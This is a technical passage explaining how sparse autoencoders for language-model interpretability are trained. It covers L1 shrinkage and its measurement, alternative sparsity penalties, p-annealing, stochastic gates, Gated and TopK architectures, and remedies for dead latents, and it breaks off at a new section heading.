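Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage, which they call feature suppression, in the six-layer language model Pythia-70m (*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, 2024). They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional activations after each layer, using an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. On average, the reconstructions were between 84% and 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

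Their theoretical example is a single feature that is present with probability $p$ and has strength $g$ when it is. In their loss, which divides the squared error by the number of dimensions $d$, the best latent value is

$$g - \frac{\lambda d}{2}$$

With a sparsity coefficient of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, a feature's value shrinks by about 0.51, and a feature weaker than that would disappear. The formula does not include the probability $p$, so a rare feature should shrink by the same amount as a common one.

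The ratio of lengths is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction can also be too short when a latent is missing. Suppose an SAE reconstructs $(3,\ 4)$ as $(0,\ 4)$. The ratio is 4/5, but no active latent has shrunk, and scaling the reconstruction up would only increase the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ask what single factor would most improve the reconstructions. They define the relative reconstruction bias as

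$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $1/\gamma'$ to zero gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ lowers the average squared error. The SAE that outputs 1/2 for an activation of 1 has $\gamma = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and doubling its output makes it exact. The reconstruction of $(3,\ 4)$ as $(0,\ 4)$ has $\gamma = 16/16 = 1$.

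Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs trained with the classic loss on the neuron activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, had a $\gamma$ below 1, and that it fell further as $\lambda$ increased. The same was true in Pythia-2.8B, a much larger relative of the model that Wright and Sharkey used. Since a higher $\lambda$ also gives a lower L0, shrinkage is worst in the sparsest SAEs. Comparing an L1-trained SAE with another design at a single L0 is therefore misleading, because the disadvantage from shrinkage varies with L0.

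### Correcting the values after training

Wright and Sharkey tried to correct the values without retraining the SAE from scratch. They inserted a learned scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then continued training on squared error alone. This can't change which latents are active while the encoder is frozen. When they also let the encoder's weights or biases change, L0 rose sharply in every version they tried. Without a penalty, the SAE can reduce the squared error by activating more latents.

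Their procedure resembles a known remedy for shrinkage in the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The penalty both selects variables and shrinks their coefficients, so statisticians can use the Lasso to choose the variables and then refit the coefficients without the penalty.

Averaged over the six layers, training only the scaling factors lowered the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) between the original model and the model with the SAE's output in place. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. In the third layer, perplexity fell from 85.3 to 75.2 while L0 stayed at 45.5. These gains were worthwhile for a short extra training run, but at least three-quarters of the average perplexity gap remained. The reconstructions in the first five layers were still 2% to 8% too short. Wright and Sharkey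 thought this might be because the encoder was missing features.

The sizes of the corrections only partly agreed with the theory. As predicted, latents with weaker activations needed larger scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the scaling factor and the logarithm of a latent's average strength in the layer examined most closely. But the scaling factors also correlated with the logarithm of how often a latent was active, at 0.79, where the theory predicts no correlation. The derivation treats each latent separately and assumes little interference from the others. A real SAE activates many overlapping latents at once, so there is no reason to expect every latent to lose exactly the same amount.

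The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* welcomed this approach. The team had come to believe that shrinkage was at least part of the reason its SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than it had hoped. If shrinkage were the main problem with L1, correcting the values would recover most of the performance lost to the penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L. Their Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from its value, and applies L1 only to the first computation. They compared it with an ordinary L1-trained SAE of the same width, and with a third SAE made by freezing the ordinary one and learning a scaling factor and a shift for each latent's value. The third SAE kept the ordinary one's encoder and decoder directions, so any improvement had to come from more accurate values. It no longer showed shrinkage, but its loss recovered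 at a given L0 was only slightly better than the ordinary SAE's, and most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the Gated SAE also learns better directions.

### How L1 changes the directions

For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions, $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and each has strength 1 when present. Half of the activations contain both features, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second. An SAE with two latents can represent all of them exactly by learning these two directions.

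With $\lambda = 0.5$, L1 lowers each active latent from 1 to 0.75. When both features are present, the reconstruction is $(0.75,\ 0.75)$, leaving an error of $(0.25,\ 0.25)$. Gradient descent moves each active decoder column towards this error. The columns have a fixed length, so they can't grow along their own directions, but they can turn towards each other. When only one feature is present, the error lies along that feature's own direction, so at first it doesn't turn the column back.

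We can compare the true directions with the tilted pair $(0.96,\ 0.28)$ and $(0.28,\ 0.96)$, setting the latents in each case to the values that minimize the classic loss. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce both sets of values exactly.

| Average over activations | True directions | Tilted directions |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L1 | 1.125 | 0.999 |
| Squared error | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| Classic loss, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.656 | 0.611 |
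| Squared error after the best rescaling | 0 | 0.041 |

The tilted directions have a lower classic loss than the true directions, although their L0 is the same and their squared error is higher. Their L1 is lower because two directions that point partly the same way need smaller values to reconstruct an activation that contains both features. With an L0 penalty instead of L1, the true directions would have the lower loss, since they allow an exact reconstruction with the same number of latents.

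Rescaling the latents after training lets the SAE with the true directions reconstruct its inputs exactly. The SAE with the tilted directions still has an error of 0.041, because its first latent adds some of the second feature even when only the first feature is present. The frozen SAE in the GELU-1L experiment was limited in the same way, because its values could change but not its directions. The example shows that L1 alone can cause such an error, but not how large the effect is in a language model, where there are far more features and most pairs rarely occur together.

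Rajamanoharan and colleagues also compared the learned dictionaries on their own, replacing each SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a faster variant of orthogonal matching pursuit. Gradient pursuit found a code for every activation and let them set L0 directly. The Gated dictionaries had what they call a small but real advantage at most values of L0. Among the L1-trained SAEs, those trained with a weaker penalty often had better dictionaries, even for very sparse codes. For codes with about 10 active latents, a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of around 100 worked better than one from an SAE trained at an L0 of 10.

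This would follow if a stronger L1 penalty damages the directions more, but there are other possible explanations. An SAE with a higher L0 also updates more of its decoder columns on each input, which may help it learn them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the result could partly be an artefact of the many weakly active latents in L1-trained SAEs, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

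L1 training can also produce a good dictionary. The best dictionary from an L1-trained SAE (L0 of about 99) was comparable to the best from a Gated SAE (L0 of about 20). Much of the Gated SAE's advantage at low L0 must therefore come from its encoder. With L1, the penalty that produces a sparse encoder also acts on the dictionary, so the experimenter can't get the denser SAE's dictionary with the sparser SAE's code length.

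L1 can also stop a latent from finding a useful direction. Early in training, a latent whose direction doesn't yet help the reconstruction still adds to the penalty whenever it is active, so gradient descent pushes its value down. If it is no longer active on any input, it gets no gradient through the ReLU and can't recover. In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic called this a constant struggle in training SAEs and blamed it for the large groups of almost inactive latents in its widest dictionaries. Training with L1 can largely avoid this problem. By April, Anthropic had switched to the weighted penalty and was raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end.

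Anthropic nevertheless moved away from plain L1. It confirmed that Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs (which keep a fixed number of latents active) both had a clearly better trade-off between L0 and squared error. A later training recipe by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic gives each latent a learned threshold.

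## Penalties that lie between L1 and L0

Some researchers keep the ordinary ReLU SAE and change only the penalty. In place of the sum of the latents' values, they use

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \varphi(z_i)$$

where $\varphi$ is zero at zero, rises steeply for small values and flattens for large ones. If $\varphi(z) = z$, this is the L1 penalty. If $\varphi$ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $z$ is positive, it is $\lambda$ times L0. A curve between the two comes closer to counting the active latents than L1 does, but still has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

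### The curves and their slopes

The square root is one such curve. It is one of the Lp penalties, which raise each value to a power $p$ below 1. Another choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* (Farrell, 2024) used $z/(z + \epsilon)$, which also levels off at 1, and sooner when the constant $\epsilon$ is small. The last two columns of the table compare a code with one latent at 4 to a code with four latents at 1.

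| Penalty | $\varphi(z)$ | Slope for $z > 0$ | One latent at 4 | Four latents at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $z$ | $1$ | 4 | 4 |
| Square root | $\sqrt{z}$ | $1/(2\sqrt{z})$ | 2 | 4 |
| Lp with $p = 0.2$ | $z^{p}$ | $p\,z^{p-1}$ | 1.3 | 4 |
| tanh | $\tanh z$ | $1 - \tanh^2 z$ | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Farrell, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $z/(z+\epsilon)$ | $\epsilon/(z+\epsilon)^2$ | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| L0 | $1$ | $0$ | 1 | 4 |

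L1 doesn't distinguish between the two codes, while every other penalty in the table is lower for the single latent.

Making all the values ten times smaller changes the ratio between the two scores for tanh, but not for the Lp penalties. With tanh, one latent at 0.4 then scores 0.38 and four latents at 0.1 together score 0.40, so tanh hardly separates them better than L1 does. Anyone who uses tanh or Farrell's function therefore has to decide how large a value should count as fully active.

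The flatter curves also cause less shrinkage. When a single latent has to reconstruct a number $x$, its best non-zero value $f$ satisfies

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\varphi'(f)$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of the penalty. With $x = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, L1 lowers the latent to 3.5 and the square root lowers it to 3.87. Under tanh it loses less than 0.001.

As with L1, an SAE can lower any of these curved penalties by rescaling its encoder and decoder. This may be why Farrell found that fixing the length of the decoder columns helped even without an L1 penalty, though he had not investigated the result.

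### What the bend costs

Even with a fixed dictionary, a curve that flattens makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose one latent has to reconstruct $x = 1$ under a square-root penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$:

$$(1 - f)^2 + 0.5\sqrt{f}$$

The lowest loss is about 0.48, at $f \approx 0.87$. The loss at $f = 0$ is 1, but this is also a local minimum, because the slope of the square root grows without limit as $f$ approaches zero. Gradient descent that starts below $f \approx 0.016$ therefore moves the latent to zero. With L1 and the same $\lambda$, gradient descent would reach $f = 0.75$ from any starting point.

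This matters most for latents that have not yet learned a useful direction. They tend to be weakly active, and the square root penalty pushes weak activations down hardest, so it can easily kill them. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so at the same $\lambda$ it pushes weak latents down no harder than L1 does. Farrell's function has a maximum slope of $1/\epsilon$, which is 5 in the table.

The flat part of the curve has a different drawback. The slope of tanh at a value of 4 is about 0.001, so the penalty barely lowers a latent that is strongly active on nearly every token, even though that latent adds 1 to L0 on each of those tokens. Reducing the shrinkage of strong latents therefore also weakens the pressure to switch them off.

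Early trials of a square-root penalty, on the third layer of Pythia-70m in 2024, gave a lower cross-entropy than L1 at the same L0, but the advantage disappeared at an L0 of around 15. Much of the gain came from reconstructions closer in length to the original activations, as one would expect from less shrinkage. Taking the square root twice ($p = 0.25$) gave worse results than taking it once.

### Tanh and frequently active latents

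In February 2024 Anthropic described SAEs trained with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B z)$$

whose slope is $A$ near zero and almost nothing at large values. The team wanted to push barely active latents towards zero as hard as L1 does without shrinking the strong ones. The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than L1-trained ones, often by a wide margin, though the note doesn't name the language model or give figures for L0.

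The tanh SAEs' latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that were active very often. The tanh SAEs had many more of these than the L1-trained ones, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range didn't fix the problem, nor did several small changes to the architecture.

The flat tail of the tanh penalty is an obvious possible cause of the very frequent latents, and Anthropic's team considered whether L1 works partly because it penalises strong activity. The simplest version of this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty would remove these latents, but they remained when the team raised it. The team had no firm explanation and stopped pursuing tanh.

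Later in 2024, Anthropic found frequently active latents in two other designs that reduce shrinkage, and examined some of them. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, dozens of latents were active on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. The results at lower L0 were much better. Anthropic did not retest tanh, but inferred from these results that its tanh latents might have been less of a problem than it had thought, at least in wide and very sparse SAEs.

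By January 2025 Anthropic was using tanh again, in a recipe that also gives each latent a learned threshold. The sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tanh\!\big(4\, z_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big)$$

so a latent with a unit-length column already counts as 0.96 when its value is 0.5. The recipe raises $\lambda$ from zero over the whole of training. It also adds a small penalty on latents that are not active, which gives them a gradient, and the team found this extremely helpful in preventing dead latents. The notes don't compare tanh with other penalties in this setting.

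### Farrell's approximation of L0

Farrell trained five SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads and adds to) of GPT-2 small at layer 1. He set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 and varied $\lambda$. His baseline was an L1-trained SAE released by Joseph Bloom, and he matched its dictionary size, batch size and number of training steps.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
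| L1 baseline | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| $\lambda = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| $\lambda = 3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| $\lambda = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| $\lambda = 9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

Three of the five have a lower L0 and a lower error than the baseline. The sparsest uses 37% fewer latents per token and has 15% lower error. Farrell saw similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

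The new penalty doesn't deserve all the credit, because the loss had another new term. If $s_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, this term adds

$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log_{10} 10^{-5} - \log_{10} s_i\big)$$

with a small weight of its own. It penalises any latent that is active on fewer than one token in 100,000, and so protects latents from dying. When Farrell removed it, many latents died and the error became much larger. With this term and an ordinary L1 penalty, he got a similar error at roughly twice the L0. The new curve does seem to improve sparsity, then, but only when something else keeps the latents alive.

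The new SAEs also had a few very frequent latents. The one trained with $\lambda = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ had seven that were active on more than 20% of tokens, and the baseline had none. Farrell found them reasonably interpretable. Several responded to a token's position in the text, and one to short prepositions such as "on" and "at". He also tried tanh, which gave a worse L0 and error than his own function. It produced no very frequent latents, although it had done so in Anthropic's experiments. He checked some random latents and could interpret them, but did not compare them systematically with those of an L1-trained SAE.

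### Lowering p during training

The closer $p$ is to zero, the closer the Lp penalty is to L0, but the more easily training gets stuck. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, dealt with this by changing $p$ as training goes on, a method they call p-annealing. At step $s$ the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i^{\,p_s}$$

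For the first 10,000 steps $p$ stays at 1, which is ordinary L1 training. It then falls linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. This schedule is meant to let L1 bring the SAE close to a good solution before the penalty moves towards L0. In early experiments with a low $p$ from the start, training got stuck in local optima.

The sparsity coefficient has to change along with $p$. A latent at 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the sum when $p = 1$ but 0.63 when $p = 0.2$, so a $\lambda$ that suits the end of training is far too weak at the beginning. After each step the method therefore sets

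$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum z_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum z_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

where both sums run over all latents in the most recent batches. The total penalty on those batches is then the same before and after the change in $p$, but more of it falls on weak latents and less on strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on Othello games. For each model, they trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional activations after the sixth of eight layers. On plots of loss recovered against L0, p-annealing did consistently better than a constant L1 penalty. It also reduced shrinkage about as much as Gated SAEs do.

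The researchers used board games to check the latents against known facts, such as whether there is a knight on f3. For each fact, they found the latent that best detected it, then averaged these latents' detection scores. SAEs trained with p-annealing scored higher than L1-trained ones and about the same as Gated SAEs. On the chess model, Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the loss, but they need 50% more computation for each forward pass. An SAE trained with p-annealing is an ordinary ReLU SAE once training ends, so using it needs no extra computation.

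These results don't show how many latents p-annealing kills. *Aligned Training* reports that about 27% of latents were dead in SAEs with 4,096 latents trained by p-annealing on Pythia-160M. In L1-trained SAEs of that size, about 20% were dead. The penalty's steep slope near zero may explain the difference, although the two figures come from separate comparisons.

*Aligned Training* applies its remedy to the encoder and decoder rather than the penalty. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder column. If a single latent with no biases reconstructs an activation $x$ exactly, then $x = (w_i \cdot x)\, d_i$, which is only possible when $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In trained SAEs, this product clusters near one for many latents and near zero for a substantial minority. The latents near zero tend to be hard to interpret and to be missing from other SAEs trained on the same activations.

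Aligned training fixes the product at one for every latent. Gradient descent adjusts a free vector $u_i$, from which the method computes the encoder weights:

$$w_i = u_i + \frac{1 - u_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}\, d_i$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $d_i$ gives $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$, whatever $u_i$ is. Adding $c\,d_i$ to an activation therefore raises the latent's encoder sum by $c$, and $w_i$ can no longer become orthogonal or opposed to the direction that the latent writes. A very negative bias could still keep a latent inactive on every input, but this seems to be rare in practice.

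When *Aligned Training* combined this constraint with p-annealing on Pythia-160M, the fraction of dead latents fell from about 27% to nearly zero at every sparsity level, and explained variance rose at most levels. P-annealing alone had slightly better recovered cross-entropy, but only at one end of the sparsity range. The steep slope of a low $p$ therefore doesn't have to cause many dead latents, at least in a small dictionary on a small model.

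### Random gates

Instead of bending the penalty, one can make the count itself smooth by introducing chance. Louizos and colleagues did this for the weights of a neural network. They multiply each weight by a gate that is on with a learned probability $\pi_j$ and off otherwise. The expected number of active weights is then

$$\sum_j \pi_j$$

If three gates are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of open gates is 1.5. Lowering the second probability to 0.4 reduces that number to 1.4. Because the expected number changes smoothly with the probabilities, gradient descent can reduce it.

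The error term is harder, because each random draw leaves a gate either on or off, and the resulting error has no useful slope with respect to $\pi_j$. Louizos and colleagues therefore replace the on-off gate with one that can also take values in between. To set a gate $g$, they draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log r - \log(1 - r) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad g = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

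The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts $\alpha$, which sets how likely the gate is to be open, while $\beta$ controls how often it lands in between. The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

$$P(g > 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log \alpha + \beta \log 11)$$

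For $\log \alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that a gate is nonzero is 0.77. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities. After training, a fixed value computed from $\alpha$ replaces each random gate.

A network's weights are the same for every input, so each gate needs only one learned probability. An SAE has to choose different latents for different activations, so its encoder would need to produce a separate probability for every latent on every input. SAE researchers appear to have made little use of the method, although *Clarity* (2026) discusses it as background for sparse concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on human-readable concepts.

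Random gates also leave the problem of choosing $\lambda$. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained an image classifier with this penalty. As they raised $\lambda$ over several orders of magnitude, more than 80% of the gates stayed active, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. They point out that in a non-convex problem, some levels of sparsity may not be reachable with any value of $\lambda$.

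They solved this by choosing the share of active gates in advance and treating it as a limit. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the share exceeds the limit and returns to zero once it no longer does. Training can then optimize for accuracy alone. This method reliably produced the chosen share and was no less accurate than using the penalty.

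## Fixing the count in the architecture: Gated and TopK autoencoders

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and estimates their values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that only the choice of latents needs a sparsity penalty, and that the same penalty biases the values. Their Gated SAE, from April 2024, computes the two separately and applies L1 only to the choice. Two months later, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty from the loss and built an encoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

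### Two paths through the encoder

Even without an L1 penalty, an ordinary ReLU encoder has only one bias per latent to control both whether the latent is active and how large its value is. The bias sets the level at which the latent becomes active, and the latent's value grows from zero at that level. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a feature present on half of all inputs. Along the latent's direction, the activation's strength is around 0 when the feature is absent (standard deviation 1) and around 2 when it is present (standard deviation 0.5).

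A latent with an activation threshold of 0 gets the strength right, but it is also active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16%, but it also reduces strengths of 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.5 and 1.5. Doubling the output corrects the average but gives 1 and 3, which are too far apart.

The Gated SAE computes two sums for each latent, one for the gate and one for the magnitude:

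$$g_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}$$

The latent's value is

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$$

The latent is active only when $g_i$ is positive, and its value is then $m_i$. In the example, a gate bias of −1 and a magnitude bias of 0 keep the latent inactive below 1 and still give 1.5 and 2.5 their correct values.

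Both paths use the same weights $w_i$ and differ only in a learned scale $e^{r_i}$ and their biases. Sharing the weights adds only two parameters per latent, while separate weights would make the SAE about 50% larger. Sharing also makes the two paths equivalent to a single encoder sum followed by a thresholded activation function called JumpReLU, because the gate is open exactly when $m_i$ exceeds $b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i} b_i^{\text{gate}}$.

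### How to train a gate

Each gate is 1 when open and 0 when closed, so an L1 penalty on the gates would equal L0 and give no useful gradient. The reconstruction error can't train the gates either, because a small change to $g_i$ doesn't change the output unless $g_i$ crosses zero. The gate biases appear nowhere else in the encoder, so they would keep their starting values throughout training.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply L1 to the positive part of $g_i$, before the step function, and add an auxiliary reconstruction:

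$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{aux}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{aux}}$ is the decoder's output when the latents take the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)$ instead of $z_i$. Without this third term, the penalty would only push the gate biases down, and gates would close whether or not their latents were useful. With the term, a gate sum stays positive if using its latent lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty.

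The last two terms together are the classic loss, applied to the gate sums. The gate sums therefore shrink like the latents of an ordinary SAE, but the main reconstruction doesn't use their size. Suppose again that one latent reconstructs a single number $x$, with $\lambda = 1$. The best gate sum is $x - 0.5$, so the gate is open whenever $x$ is above 0.5. The magnitude path has no penalty on its output, so it learns to output $x$ itself. The result is hard thresholding, with a cutoff of $\lambda/2$ instead of the $\sqrt{\lambda}$ of a true L0 penalty.

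The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the decoder itself. Otherwise the decoder columns would partly adapt to the shrunken gate sums, and L1 would again influence their directions. In tests on the one-layer model GELU-1L, letting this term update the decoder worsened the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Removing the scale $e^{r_i}$ also worsened it somewhat, and giving the two paths separate weights was slightly worse than sharing them.

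Running the decoder twice increases the computation for each training update by 50%. Total training time usually increases much less, because much of it is spent generating activations or reading them from disk.

### Half the latents for the same loss

To compensate for the extra computation Gated SAEs use, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between loss recovered and L0 on GELU-1L, at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at nearly all the sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites, they needed about half the L0 for the same loss recovered. The Gated SAEs also showed almost no shrinkage, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

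The detailed results for Gemma-7B show how much the gap varies. The table pairs SAEs trained on the residual stream at two layers, matched to have nearly equal loss recovered. The Gated SAEs had 131,072 latents and the ordinary ones 196,608.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents not dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 97.5% |
| 20 | Ordinary | 27.8 | 97.15% | 88.4% |
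| 6 | Gated | 4.3 | 97.83% | 97.5% |
| 6 | Ordinary | 25.4 | 97.90% | 38.9% |

At layer 20 the ordinary SAE used more than twice as many latents per token as the Gated SAE, although it also had more live latents. At layer 6 it used almost six times as many, but most of its latents were dead. The layer 6 gap is due at least as much to a failed training run as to the gate, so layer 20 is the fairer comparison.

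Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether Gated SAEs' latents were easier to interpret. Raters looked at 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They tried to explain when each latent was active, then rated it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. With these ratings scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave p = 0.060. These results suggest that Gated latents are at least about as interpretable as ordinary ones, but not that halving L0 made them clearly more interpretable.

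### Keeping the k largest

Gao and colleagues took their activation function, TopK, from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders of 2013. The encoder computes its sums as usual, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The TopK loss needs no sparsity penalty because the architecture fixes L0 at $k$. The experimenter can set $k$ to 32 and get an L0 of 32 without training several SAEs to find the right $\lambda$.

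To see which latents learn from one input, suppose an SAE with five latents, $k = 2$ and a decoder bias of zero receives the activation $(2.5,\ 2.0)$ from the first worked example.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder sum | Value after TopK | Slope of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
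| 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 3 give the reconstruction $(2.2,\ 1.6)$, which leaves an error of $(0.3,\ 0.4)$. The slope for an active latent is −2 times the overlap between its direction and this error. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent raises both values and turns both decoder columns towards the error. Only the reconstruction term can lower the values, so TopK causes no shrinkage.

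The other three latents receive no gradient. Latent 4's direction overlaps with the error by 0.48, more than latent 1's does. Its sum is positive, so an ordinary ReLU SAE would have kept it active and adjusted it. TopK treats the chosen set as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the gradient contains no information about whether a different pair would be better. The set changes only when weight updates happen to change the ranking of the sums.

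On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. Dead latents don't explain the difference, because the ReLU SAEs had few of them. TopK was further ahead on downstream loss than on squared error.

To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, while in TopK SAEs they moved less and in no consistent direction. The improved values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, consistent with what Rajamanoharan and colleagues found when they rescaled an ordinary SAE's latents.

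Some of TopK's benefit is available without training on it. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only the largest latents was sometimes better than training it with a stronger penalty to a similar L0. Removing weak latents may also help with interpretation. The researchers generated simple explanations of latents from patterns of tokens. At a similar L0, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

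### Latents that stop learning

Selecting latents by rank makes it easy for them to die. A latent in an ordinary SAE dies when its encoder sum is never positive, but in a TopK SAE, even a latent whose sums are often positive can die if $k$ others always have larger ones. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such latents as stuck, because their encoder weights receive no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with about two million latents on GPT-2 small. They counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for 10 million tokens.

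One countermeasure is to start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder column. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which uses the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error of the main reconstruction, the method picks the dead latents with the largest encoder sums, typically 512 of them, and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{e}$. The full loss is then

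$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. Suppose latent 4 in the example is dead and AuxK selects it. Its sum of 0.2 gives $\hat{e} = (0.16,\ 0.12)$, which leaves $(0.14,\ 0.28)$ of the error unexplained. The auxiliary loss now has a slope of −0.56 for this latent, before the weight $\alpha$, so gradient descent raises its sum and turns its column towards the part that is still missing. Once the latent is useful enough to rank among the $k$ largest on some input, the main loss trains it too.

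*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) holds $e$ fixed when computing this gradient, so the gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder columns. Otherwise, training could lower the auxiliary loss by changing the active latents to leave an error that is easier for the dead latents to reconstruct.

AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. Together with the parallel starting weights, it reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares SAEs trained with and without the auxiliary loss, using 9,216 latents and text embeddings from a Gemini model. With the loss, the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$ and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$. Each average covers only three runs, and the results varied a good deal between them, but the reduction is far larger than that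 variation.

If the auxiliary path includes a ReLU, latents with negative sums still get no gradient. Latent 2 in the example has a sum of −0.4, so the ReLU sets it to zero, even though its direction would help reduce the error. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) instead uses a leaky rectifier in the auxiliary path, which lets a reduced signal through for negative sums. A small synthetic test confirmed that this restores the gradient, but it didn't measure how many latents recover in a full training run.

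### One budget for a whole batch

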